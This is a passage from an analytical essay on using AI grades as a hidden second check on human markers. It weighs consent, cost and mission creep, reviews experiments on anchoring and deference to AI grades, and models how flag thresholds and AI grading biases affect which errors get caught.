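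Twenty-five people can't represent students and academics in general, but other evidence suggests their unease is common. Chris Abercrombie, president of New Zealand's secondary teachers' union, told Newstalk ZB that the union had heard that young people may not want a machine to grade their writing. The Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026) reports that students at the University of Auckland feel they are not getting value for money if AI designs or grades their assessments. Copeland (2026) similarly argues in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that students miss out on the expertise they came to university for if an AI drafts the comments on their work with little input from the instructor.

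Most of these objections are to AI doing the grading. They are much weaker against a hidden check, because a person still reads the whole essay, writes the comments, can discuss them with the student and keeps getting practice at grading. OPRAISE's advisory board similarly accepted AI that scrutinises human judgement but not AI that replaces it. The report lists a parallel AI grade that triggers a review among the possible uses, although it considers the AI systems not yet accurate enough for use in any assessment.

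Dickinson says students are usually "vehemently opposed" when asked about AI in grading, but he gives such surveys little weight because they rarely specify what the AI would do or whether a person would be involved. A student might hate the idea of a machine grading their essay and still want one to catch a page the grader missed. Researchers would have to ask students about that use directly.

### Consent and student data

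The hidden check is fully open to objections about data privacy, because the AI has to process every student's work, including the great majority that never gets a flag. In a National Education Union poll, published in *Parents back unions' urgent call to make education staff central to AI*, 53% of British parents had concerns about AI in schools. Data privacy was one of the most common worries, at 51%. The poll was about AI in schools generally, but this worry clearly applies to the hidden check too.

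Careful design can address some privacy concerns. The Brussels team sent the model only cropped images of answers, with no names. That works well for calculus, but less well for an essay in which a student describes a family illness. OpRaise used essays that 125 students had volunteered, and chose only AI systems that met strict privacy requirements.

A check meant to protect every student is harder to make voluntary. Students who refuse it lose the protection unless the university pays for another person to read their work, but if no one can refuse, the university sends students' writing to an AI whether they like it or not. Supporters might answer that students rarely choose how a university checks its grades, and that plagiarism software already processes their essays. This is a fair reply on privacy, but it won't persuade someone who objects to an AI reading the essay at all.

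Universities should at least tell students about the check, which they can do while still hiding the AI grade from the first grader. Abercrombie wants students to know when AI is involved, and the Auckland union is asking for openness about how the university uses it. Some OpRaise participants thought people might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". That could tempt a university to use the softer name, but students who agreed to the tool without knowing it was AI would not have meaningfully consented.

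### Paying another person instead

Unions often say that money for AI would be better spent on staff. Kate Bell of the TUC, the British trade union federation, says in the NEU's statement that AI "cannot fix underfunding, staff shortages and overwhelming workloads". This isn't a rejection of AI in general. In the NEU's *State of education* survey, 76% of teachers used AI tools for their work, but only 7% used them for marking.

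The obvious alternative to an AI check is to spend the money on a second human reader. A second person can notice that a fluent essay is off topic, which an AI might miss, and the first grader can learn from comparing grades. No student's work has to be sent to a machine. On the GRE, a full second reading improved scoring slightly more than the machine check did.

But having a second person read every essay takes a lot of work. Copeland imagines an instructor with 50 economics essays of 1,500 words each. A second reader would have to read all 75,000 words again. If a hidden check flagged 10% of the essays, the reviewer would read only five, or 7,500 words.

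It is fairer to compare two ways of spending the same budget. If the university can afford to have someone reread 7,500 words, it could choose five essays at random or the five that the AI flagged. Choosing at random needs no AI, raises no question of consent and gives an unbiased estimate of how often graders disagree. Using the AI is worthwhile only if its five essays turn up enough additional grading mistakes to justify the cost and the objections. A university could find out by doing both for a year. People who want AI kept out on principle would reject even a trial, but those whose main concern is money might accept one.

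### Would a check stay a check?

Opponents also fear that a check is only the first step toward a larger role for AI, and the history of the GRE gives them some support. At first, ETS had two people score every essay. In 2008 it replaced one of them with a machine check, and the machine's score never counted toward the result. By 2013, according to Zhang, e-rater's scores counted on the TOEFL, ETS's English test. In 2017 ETS researchers argued that they should count on the GRE too, and test coaches now say that they do. Casabianca and colleagues have since discussed combining several AI scores "in the absence of human ratings", which could remove people from contributory scoring, a method that began by adding a machine's score to a person's.

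Other institutions are also considering larger roles for AI. The researchers who named assisted corrective grading presented it as an early step on a scale that ends with AI grading alone. Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reported that New Zealand's education minister said AI was already doing some marking and that the national exam authority, NZQA, was confident it could handle almost all assessments by 2028.

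People who want to give AI more weight have a reasonable case. ETS researchers tested the combined score before recommending it, and in Bridgeman's data it predicted performance better than scores where AI only checked the human grade. NZQA says in *Embracing AI in student assessments* that it will expand AI marking only where AI proves at least as good as people. If a machine keeps passing fair tests, refusing to use it also harms students, who get less accurate grades or wait longer for them.

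Opponents can accept all of those results and still object, because the tests measure how well scores agree with or predict other scores. They don't measure whether students feel that somebody read their work, or whether academics are losing the ability to judge it. An institution that expands its use of AI whenever the scores look good could end up with a grading system that its students and staff would not have chosen.

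Money adds to the pressure, because a hidden check is an extra expense where one person grades each essay. The check also makes it cheaper to give AI a larger role, since an office looking for savings would already own a system that can grade every essay. It would only need to show the AI grades to the graders, or stop paying some graders.

The GRE is still only one example, and an imperfect one, because ETS introduced its check to save money on second readings. A university that adds a check to protect students might behave differently. It could decide in advance that the AI grade will never count towards a result, publish how often reviews change a grade, and require a new decision by staff and students before any expansion. These rules would answer much of the objection if they lasted, but a later administration with a smaller budget could repeal them.

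### Where the three positions divide

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle it. Much of the rest comes down to four questions.

The first is whether seeing an AI grade changes the grade a person gives, an effect called anchoring. If it hardly does, there is little reason to hide the AI grade, and the Brussels method offers the same second opinion with less work. If the effect is strong, a person who approves an AI's grades may not be much of a check on them.

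The second is about error detection. A hidden check is worthwhile only if large discrepancies often point to human mistakes. If they mostly come from the AI's own weaknesses, reviewers will waste their time, and having people second-mark a random sample looks better.

The third is that graders who know an AI is checking them might start giving the grades they expect it to give. The check would then lose part of its main advantage over showing them the AI grade, and opponents would have another reason to keep AI out altogether.

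Finally, the three positions differ on accountability. All three can leave a person's name on the final grade, but they disagree about how much of the judgement has to be that person's own and who should answer to a student when the grade is wrong.

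## Does seeing an AI grade change the human grade?

Suppose the person grading the history essay would have given it 8 on their own, but sees the AI's 15 first and gives it 11. The grader has moved 3 of the 7 points toward the AI's grade, or 43% of the way, and the discrepancy has shrunk from −7 to −4. A check with a threshold of 4 would no longer flag the essay.

Three things could have caused the move. One is anchoring, which a number from any source could cause. The grader may also have given the number extra weight because a machine produced it, which is a form of automation bias. Or the grader may have read less carefully because the work seemed already done. These causes call for different remedies. If the cause is anchoring, a colleague's grade does as much harm as an AI's. If graders are deferring to the machine, training might help. If they are skimming, having them grade before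 they see the AI's grade might be enough.

A changed grade doesn't prove bias, though, because some movement toward the AI's grade is sensible. In the earlier averaging example, the AI's grade deserved 20% of the weight, so a perfectly rational grader would move a fifth of the way toward it, from 8 to 9.4. Cases in which the AI is wrong and the grader could have noticed are better evidence of bias.

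### The pull of any number

Research on judges shows that even an irrelevant number can sway experts. In a 2006 experiment described in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Englich and colleagues found that experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences towards randomly generated numbers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of human and automated decisions in courts, lists further controlled experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed the same weakness. These experiments didn't study grading, but choosing a sentence in months is similar to choosing a grade out of 20, because in both tasks a person turns a complicated judgement into a number and several numbers would be defensible.

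Blind double marking already guards against this between human examiners, and a hidden AI check applies the same precaution to a machine.

The human grade should also be hidden from the AI, because it can influence the AI's grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested language models that scored answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the model also saw a "prior score" that was presented as genuine but drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. If the model judged independently, its average score would be the same with or without the prior score. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise this independence. The same problem could easily arise in practice, because a scanned exam script may include the first grader's ticks and totals. If the model reads the 8 in the margin and gives the history essay an 11 because of it, the AI grade is no longer an independent check.

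### Deference to a machine: the Greek experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) reports the largest experiment on teachers and AI grades, which studied deference. The researchers asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to look again at a grade that was plainly wrong.

Each teacher saw a five-part exercise in a subject they taught, with a list of which parts were correct. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10. The survey software randomly attributed this grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system, and randomly set the number of correct parts to four or one. Four correct parts deserve an 8 and one deserves a 2, so the 5 was three points too harsh in the first case and three points too lenient in the second. The teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

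Goulas and colleagues measured the outcome as the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. Suppose a teacher sees four correct parts and a grade of 5, and raises the grade to 6. The fair grade is 8, so the gap is 2. The gap would be 3 if the teacher left the grade at 5, 0 if the teacher raised it to 8, and 1 if the teacher raised it to 9.

| The suggested 5 was | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
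|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they believed an AI had made it. The headline figure is 22% more, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14%. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics. Adjusting is legitimate, but 22% should be treated as approximate because the adjustment raised the estimate by half even though random assignment had already made the groups similar.

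When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so an effect can't be ruled out. A combined analysis did find that the effect of the label depended on the direction of the error. If that holds up, human checkers are most likely to leave an AI's mistake uncorrected when the grade is too harsh. The Cambridge-led team found that AI systems graded the best psychology essays too low, so strong students might be harmed most when a teacher defers to the AI.

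The reasons for the deference are less clear. The teachers rated the source of the 5 on its ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and the clarity of its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect in the harsh case and perceived responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the team estimated them separately and the ratings overlap. The teachers gave the ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just agreed with it. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both cases, though by less in the harsh one, which makes its explanation based on ability hard to follow.

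Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, emphasises which teachers deferred to the AI. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as good with technology, and close to zero among the others. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper is more cautious about these differences because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap. The press release's title also overstates the result, since teachers were no more accepting of a lenient grade from an AI than of one from a colleague.

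### What a comparison of labels can't show

Every teacher in the experiment saw a grade of 5, so the results can show how much more they deferred to an AI than to a colleague, but not how far either one's grade moved them from the grade they would have given alone.

That missing quantity could be much larger than the effect of the label. Suppose that teachers who saw no suggestion would all have given the harshly graded exercise an 8. A colleague's 5 would then have lowered their grades by 1.38 of a possible 3 points, or 46%, and the AI label would have added only another 7 to 10 percentage points. In that case most of the problem would be anchoring, and hiding a human colleague's grade would matter almost as much as hiding an AI's. But if some of those teachers would have given a 7 unprompted, perhaps because they thought the mistake was serious, the effect of the 5 would be smaller. The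 paper describes the teachers as anchoring strongly on the suggested grade, but that is a guess without a group who saw no suggestion.

The study's conditions may also have helped teachers correct the error in some ways and hindered them in others. Teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them, which should have made the error unusually easy to correct. But they were completing an online survey that took about seven minutes, and no real student was waiting for a result. A teacher grading a real class might take more care, or might take less if they were on their eightieth script of the evening.

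### How far graders move

A hiring experiment, *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025), comes closer to measuring the whole effect. The researchers worked with a Ghanaian charity that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants answered six essay questions, and trained evaluators graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a detailed rubric. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three routes. In the first, only the human grades counted; in the second, OpenAI's GPT-4 decided the grades; in the third, evaluators entered a grade, saw GPT-4's, and could then revise their own.

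GPT-4 gave much higher grades than the evaluators. Applications graded by people alone averaged 17.7 points out of 30. After adjustment for differences between evaluators and applicants, GPT-4's totals were 4.2 points higher, and the totals from evaluators who had seen its grades were 0.74 points higher. On average, seeing the AI grade moved people about 17% of the way towards it, though given the statistical uncertainty, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third.

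Most evaluators included in the average didn't change their grade at all. When a grade differed from GPT-4's, the evaluator revised it 28.5% of the time, usually by about one point. Exact agreement with the AI rose from 36% to 47.7%. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the evaluator changed their grade to match the AI's exactly.

From these numbers we can roughly estimate how showing graders the AI grade would affect flagging. If every grader moved a fifth of the way toward the AI grade, a discrepancy of 5 points would shrink to 4 and no longer exceed a threshold of 4, but the history essay's discrepancy of 7 would shrink only to 5.6 and still trigger a review. If one grader in five adopted the AI grade and the rest ignored it, a fifth of the flags would disappear, whatever their size. The Ghanaian results look more like the second pattern, which is worse for students whose grader missed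 a page and has no benefit except lower spending on reviews.

The evaluators were also much more willing to lower their grades than to raise them. They lowered their grade in 62% of the cases where GPT-4 had given a lower one, but raised it in only 23% of the cases where GPT-4 had given a higher one. This resembles the Greek teachers' respect for harsh AI grades. It may also be that GPT-4 graded so generously that an evaluator who had given an even higher grade had good reason to reconsider.

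Following the AI more closely would probably have improved the selection. GPT-4's grades were better than the evaluators' first grades at predicting how candidates performed in later interviews, and applicants graded only by GPT-4 were 84% more likely to receive an offer than those graded only by people. Evaluators who could see GPT-4's grades did not do significantly better than those who could not. Similarly, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement when they were not.

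The Ghanaian evaluators and the radiologists followed the AI too little, which complicates the usual argument for hiding the AI grade, that graders would follow it too closely. In all these studies, people were poor at judging when to trust the AI.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing an AI verdict changed people's judgments on a task close to grading. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Everyone judged some items without AI and some with an AI verdict shown, and the researchers made the AI wrong on 4 of every 20 items. On those items, the trained tutors chose wrongly 52% of the time without AI and 66% of the time with it. For the people recruited online, the figure rose from 54% to 76%.

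The AI's correct verdicts made up for this. The trained tutors' overall accuracy barely changed, from 69.6% to 70.3%, while the online recruits' rose from 71.4% to 74.2%. But a hidden check needs graders who don't make the same mistakes as the AI, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

### When the work seems already done

Seeing an AI grade could make a grader do a worse job even if it doesn't sway their own judgment of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. In grading, accepting an AI's 15 takes one click, whereas changing it to an 8 means working out a reason and perhaps defending it to a student.

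Awuah and colleagues found signs of reduced effort even though their evaluators had to commit to a grade before seeing the AI's. The software told evaluators at the start of each application whether they would get AI help. When they expected help, they spent about 10% less time on each answer before entering their first grade. This doesn't necessarily mean they graded worse, but it shows that expecting AI help can affect how people do their own grading.

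Evaluators took 13% to 17% longer per answer with AI than without it, including the time they spent looking at GPT-4's grade and considering any disagreement. The extra time might be worthwhile if it led people to discover a missed page, but in Ghana evaluators spent it reconsidering grades, with no clear benefit for the selection.

### Grading first, then looking

Asking people to grade first is still the most promising alternative to hiding the AI grade. The grader has to read the work and form a view before seeing the AI grade. If the software stores that first grade, it can compare it with the AI grade and flag the essay even if the grader later changes their grade from 8 to 15. Once the AI grade appears, the grader can also catch their own mistake without waiting for a reviewer.

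*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports encouraging results from a small trial of this order. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones in China graded 50 English essays by high-school students. They then saw an AI system's scores, reasons and confidence levels, and could revise their own scores. The trainees' agreement with the official scores rose from 0.53 to 0.66 on weighted kappa, the measure used in the Brussels study. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, a small improvement that could be due to chance. The AI alone reached 0.73, so the experienced teachers apparently did more than copy its scores.

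The trial had no group that took a second look without AI, and a second look alone might have helped. As in the IU experiment, using the official scores as the benchmark also favours the AI, because the researchers had trained it on other scores from the same exams. Any teacher who moved towards the AI's score was therefore likely to move towards the official score too.

Grading before seeing the AI's grade doesn't remove its influence on the final grade, as the revisions in Ghana show. It also leaves the first grader to judge their own work, whereas a hidden check sends it to someone else. A severe grader may reject the AI's higher grade every time. An exam office could deal with both problems by letting the first grader correct only slips, such as a missed page or a wrong total, and sending any other large discrepancy to a reviewer. It would also be better not to tell graders in advance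 which essays will come with an AI grade, although graders who know about the system might still adjust to it, as they might under a hidden check.

A more cautious version shows the grader AI comments but never an AI grade. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* proposes this for one of its later stages, where the grader enters a score, say 5 out of 10, and the AI then drafts an explanation of that score for the student. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a field experiment in which teaching assistants received an AI draft of the feedback only after they had finished grading. This can save graders work on comments without showing them a competing grade. One risk is that a model asked to justify a grade will usually produce a justification, so a grade of 8 that resulted from a missed page could reach the student with a persuasive explanation.

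### Explanations, warnings and training

Chen and colleagues found that graders caught fewer AI errors when the AI explained its reasons. When the AI was wrong, trained tutors who saw only its verdict made the wrong choice 66% of the time, compared with 75% for those who also saw a written explanation. The explanations also raised the average time per item from about 6 seconds to 10. Highlighting the relevant words in the text, without written reasons, left the error rate about the same, at 65%.

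Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so their explanations can make a wrong answer sound right. Awuah and colleagues saw a similar effect in Ghana, where evaluators followed GPT-4's grade more often when it came with reasons, but only for essays that applicants had written without AI. The researchers suspect that evaluators who recognised AI writing could tell from the explanation that GPT-4 had not taken it into account, and so ignored its advice. If so, an explanation can help by showing graders that the AI missed something they noticed.

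Warnings are easy to give, but Megalokonomou argues in the press release that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. This is an informed opinion. Her team is developing a training programme along these lines but has not yet published a test of it.

Any such test would need to include correct AI grades as well as wrong ones. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the trained tutors were less likely than the online recruits to accept the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice and were slightly less accurate overall. A course that only made graders more suspicious of AI would probably have the same result. Graders need to be able to tell a good AI grade from a bad one, which requires already having a fair idea of what the essay deserves.

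### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would use real essays for which a panel of experienced examiners had agreed a grade. It would assign graders at random to see different things:

| What the grader sees | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No other grade | The agreed grade | Ordinary grading error |
| A grade attributed to a colleague | No other grade | The pull of a visible grade |
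| The same grade attributed to an AI | The colleague's grade | Extra deference to a machine |
| The AI grade, but only after grading | The AI grade shown at the start | How much grading first protects |

Some suggested grades would be right, and others would be too high or too low, by small or large amounts. A few essays would have a page that was easy to miss. The researchers would measure reading times and count the graders who missed the page to see whether a visible grade made people careless. They would also need to count how many large discrepancies remained in each group, because a hidden check depends on them.

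Two registered trials contain parts of this design. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to assign about 1,500 teachers to receive no AI suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade with some context and a short reason. Some of the AI grades would be wrong. Comparison with the group that gets no AI suggestion, which the Greek experiment lacked, should show how far an AI grade moves teachers from the grade they would otherwise give. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry still lists it as in development, and no results appear to be public.

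In the other trial, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), 3,000 teachers were each to grade one real handwritten script. A third would grade without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. Comparing the harsh assistant with no AI would test whether a harsh AI sways teachers as much as the Greek results suggest. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, and its results don't seem to be public either.

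Neither plan includes a colleague's grade for comparison, so neither could separate anchoring from deference to a machine. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) offers a way to do this. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians chose a diagnosis and treatment before and after seeing a test result. The result was equally accurate for everyone, but was randomly presented as either an AI prediction or a standard dipstick test. Comparing each physician's two decisions shows how far they moved, and comparing the two labels shows how much of that movement was due to the AI. Adding a group that decides again without seeing a result would show how much people change their minds anyway.

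There would be little reason to hide the AI grade if graders who saw it caught more missed pages and still corrected its mistakes as reliably as people who had never seen it. If they caught the pages but also adopted the AI's errors, the obvious compromise would be to reveal the AI grade only after they had graded, provided their first grades stayed as careful as those of people who expected no help. Hiding the grade would clearly be better if graders replaced correct grades with wrong ones even after committing to their own.

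## Do large differences point to human error?

Hiding the AI grade preserves the difference between the two grades, but that difference doesn't show which grade is wrong. If a grader gives the history essay 8 and the AI gives it 15, the grader may be 7 points too harsh, the AI may be 7 points too generous, or both may be partly wrong.

### What a discrepancy contains

Suppose every piece of work has a deserved grade, meaning the average that a large panel of experienced examiners would give it. Then:

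- human grade = deserved grade + human error
- AI grade = deserved grade + AI bias + AI error

AI bias is the part of the AI's mistake that repeats predictably, such as giving every essay 3 points too many. AI error is the part that varies unpredictably from essay to essay. Subtracting one grade from the other cancels the deserved grade:

- discrepancy = human error − AI bias − AI error

An exam office sees the discrepancy but none of the three terms behind it. It can still estimate how much of a gap the grader probably caused. If the AI has no bias, and the two kinds of error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, then:

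- expected human share of a gap = human variance ÷ (human variance + AI variance)

Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, human errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and AI errors have a standard deviation of 6. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the human share of the variance is 16 ÷ (16 + 36), or about 31%. If the human grade is 13 points below the AI's, the best guess is that the grader was 4 points too harsh and the AI 9 points too generous. A gap of 26 points would divide in the same proportions.

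By this formula, human error accounts for most of a typical gap only if the AI grades more consistently than people do. A mediocre AI may still be a useful check on a good grader, because slips don't follow the bell curve. A grader who misses a page may be 20 points off, which ordinary human errors with a spread of 4 would almost never produce. Whether a very large gap points to the grader therefore depends on how common slips are and how often the AI makes errors that large.

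### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an office grades 1,000 scripts with the spreads above, and in 20 of them a slip lowers the student's grade by 20 points. These numbers are invented, but they produce an average gap of nearly 6 points, within the range researchers have found for university essays.

| Threshold | Slips caught, out of 20 | Scripts flagged | Share of flags that are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
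| 12 points | 17 | 111 | 16% |
| 15 points | 15 | 52 | 29% |
| 18 points | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| 24 points | 6 | 7 | 87% |

At a threshold of 12, five flags in six are false alarms, meaning that the grader made no slip. In those cases the grader was typically off by 4 or 5 points, which is often within the range of legitimate judgement. Still, the 111 flagged scripts contain 17 slips, while 111 scripts chosen at random would contain only about two.

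Lowering the threshold from 18 to 12 finds five more slips but requires 87 more reviews, or about 17 per additional slip. An office might accept that extra work for a medical licensing exam but not for a weekly quiz.

The results are sensitive to both assumptions. If only 5 scripts in 1,000 contained a slip, a threshold of 18 would flag about 15 scripts and catch 3 of the slips, so the share of useful flags would fall from a half to a fifth. A more accurate AI would help a great deal. If its spread were 3 instead of 6, a threshold of 12 would catch 19 of the 20 slips and flag only 35 scripts.

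In *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) suggest calculating the threshold from the data. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, grade 70 handwritten exams 100 times at each of several settings, and averaged the results. They then calculated Bland-Altman limits, which are used in medicine to compare two measuring instruments. The limits lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average difference between the human and AI grades. An exam would be reviewed again if its difference fell outside them.

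The limits are centred on the average difference, so an AI that is 3 points too generous with everyone doesn't cause extra flags. But if the differences follow a bell curve, about 5% of exams will always fall outside the limits, or three or four out of 70. If the graders became more careful, the limits would move closer together and flag about the same number of exams. Slips also widen the limits, which makes them harder to catch. In the invented exam, the limits would sit about 15 points either side of the average, and 15 of the 50 flags would be slips. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of reviews, but it doesn't measure how many grades are wrong. Olivos and colleagues did not re-grade the exams outside their limits, so nobody knows how many of those grades were mistakes.

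### Mistakes that never raise a flag

No threshold can catch a mistake that the grader and the AI share, as with the padded but fluent essay mentioned earlier, because subtracting one grade from the other cancels whatever error they share, along with the deserved grade.

Overlapping errors also make the remaining flags less informative. If human and AI errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the expected human share of a gap would drop from 31% to 14%, because the shared errors would cancel out and leave mostly the AI's own.

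A wrong answer key could cause this kind of overlap. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models grade answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models' combined grades were off by an average of 8% of the available points when the prompt included the correct solution, and by 32% when it included a deliberately falsified one. On five questions worth several points each, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full credit.

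In a real exam, a grader who noticed that the key was faulty and didn't follow it would set off flags, which would at least bring the key to someone's attention. A grader who applied the key as written would agree with the AI, and the students would lose their points without any review. To catch this, an office needs someone to check the key itself, or at least a second AI run that works from the question alone.

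### How three models graded 761 essays

The example has so far assumed an unbiased AI, but real models are biased. OPRAISE, the Cambridge-led project, probably has the best data on this bias in essay grading. The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays, using the moderated grades from the students' actual assessments as the benchmark. They compared 27 prompts for each model, ranging from a bare instruction to a full rubric with the expected distribution of grades and a warning about bias. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt, then combined the three models' grades, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

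| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The University of Cambridge attributes the differences mainly to the range of grades, which was narrowest in Cambridge's invigilated exams and widest in Manchester Metropolitan's coursework. Because of these differences, a single threshold for a hidden check won't suit every university. If the gaps between AI and human grades follow a bell curve, a threshold of 12 would flag about one essay in 15 at Cambridge and one in four at Manchester Metropolitan.

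All three models graded closer to the middle than people did, by several points for essays that people had graded 75 or 50. Human and AI grades matched best, on average, in the upper 50s to low 60s. The AI grades were also less spread out than the human grades. On a measure where 1 means an equal spread, the results ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger version of this pattern in 50 first-year bioscience essays graded by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. The paper's statistical model predicts that the AI would give about 66 to an essay with a human grade of 50, and about 67 to one with a human grade of 80. Such an AI gives every essay close to the same grade, so a check built on it would flag very good and very bad essays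 no matter who had graded them or how carefully.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI were perfect. Essays with the highest human grades are more likely than others to have had generous graders. If deserved grades average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and human errors have a standard deviation of 4, then essays graded 75 deserve about 72 on average. A perfect AI would give them 72 and appear to grade them 3 points too low. The problem is probably worse in the bioscience study, because Kay and colleagues picked essays to cover a wide range of human grades, and a single academic had graded each one. They acknowledge that a consensus of several markers would be a better benchmark.

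Human error can't explain all of the narrowing, though. In the same example, the spread of a flawless AI's grades would be 0.89 times that of the human grades. Claude's 0.82 is not far below that, but Gemini's 0.47 is much lower.

OPRAISE cautions that its figures apply only to the models it tested. The newest model in the studies discussed here is GPT-5.5, which *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* tested. Its differences from the official scores appeared across the whole range of grades. The detailed physics rubrics may explain this as much as the newer model does. No comparable test of later models on university essays seems to be public.

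### Flags on excellent work

To see how a lean toward the middle affects a hidden check, suppose the AI's grade moves only 0.6 points from 60 for every point that an essay deserves above or below 60. An essay that deserves 80 then gets 72 on average. If the AI's unpredictable errors have a spread of 3.6, the spread of its grades is about two thirds of the human spread, well within the range that the Cambridge-led team found.

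An office can correct this by stretching the AI's grades, multiplying each one's distance from 60 by 1.67 so that a 72 becomes an 80. With a threshold of 12, the model gives these chances of a flag:

| Essay | AI grades as they come | AI grades stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves 60, no slip | 3% | 10% |
| Deserves 80, no slip | 23% | 10% |
| Deserves 60, slip costs 20 points | 93% | 87% |
| Deserves 80, slip costs 20 points | 50% | 87% |

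Without the correction, an excellent essay that the grader scored properly is about nine times as likely to go to review as an average one. If a cohort has many strong students, reviewers will spend much of their time confirming high grades.

The bias also makes it harder to catch the mistakes that hurt strong students most. If a grader misses a page of an essay that deserves 80 and gives it 60, the AI's grade of 72 is only 12 points away, and half of such mistakes go unnoticed.

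Stretching magnifies the AI's unpredictable errors along with its useful distinctions, so it causes more false alarms on average essays and nearly doubles the total number of flags in a typical cohort. The office would probably have to raise the threshold, and would then miss a few more slips among average essays. In return, the check would protect strong and weak students about equally. To work out how far to stretch, the office would need a set of essays that several examiners had graded independently, including some very good and very weak ones.

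Changing the prompt doesn't seem to be a substitute. The Cambridge-led team's best prompts still left the bias in place. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their models graded sample essays, the average gap between the combined AI grade and the average human grade dropped from 13.4 points to 3.2, but the models had mostly learned where grades usually fall. Their grades bunched more tightly than the human ones, and their ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking.

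Stretching can't fix that either, because it leaves the AI's ranking unchanged. In this case the human ranking was hardly better. Five experienced markers graded the same essays, and the average correlation between any two was 0.05, where 0 means no relation. When examiners agree so little about which essays are better, an essay may not have a deserved grade precise enough for a reviewer to find, and a 12-point gap may be weak evidence that anyone made an error.

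### Asking a second AI

Asking another model to confirm each flag would probably do little to reduce false alarms on essays. OPRAISE found that its three models agreed with one another much more than with people, and at least two of them chose the same degree class more than 99% of the time. If all three undervalue brilliant essays, a low grade from all of them is hardly better evidence of human error than a low grade from one.

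For short questions with one right answer, disagreement between models is more useful. Yeadon and colleagues ranked the 1,151 physics answers by how much their five models differed when grading without a solution. The fifth with the most disagreement contained 59% of the models' combined error. Part of that is arithmetic, since if models split between 0 and 1 on a one-point question, their average has to be wrong. Disagreement could still help an office decide which flags to trust. If the models' grades differ from each other, the gap with the human grade more likely comes from the AI. The flag deserves a closer look when every model's grade differs from the human grade.

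The correlation between model disagreement and error was 0.85 for the short questions but 0.40 for university exam questions. For essays it was −0.28, so having people review the essays the models disagreed on would have worked worse than choosing essays at random.

### Averages by grader and by group

Single flags also tend to miss a slightly severe grader, which is why the IU researchers proposed checking batch averages too. Suppose someone grades 60 scripts 3 points too low. With the original spreads of 4 and 6 and a threshold of 12, this grader would get 7 or 8 flags and a fair colleague about 6, a difference too small to notice.

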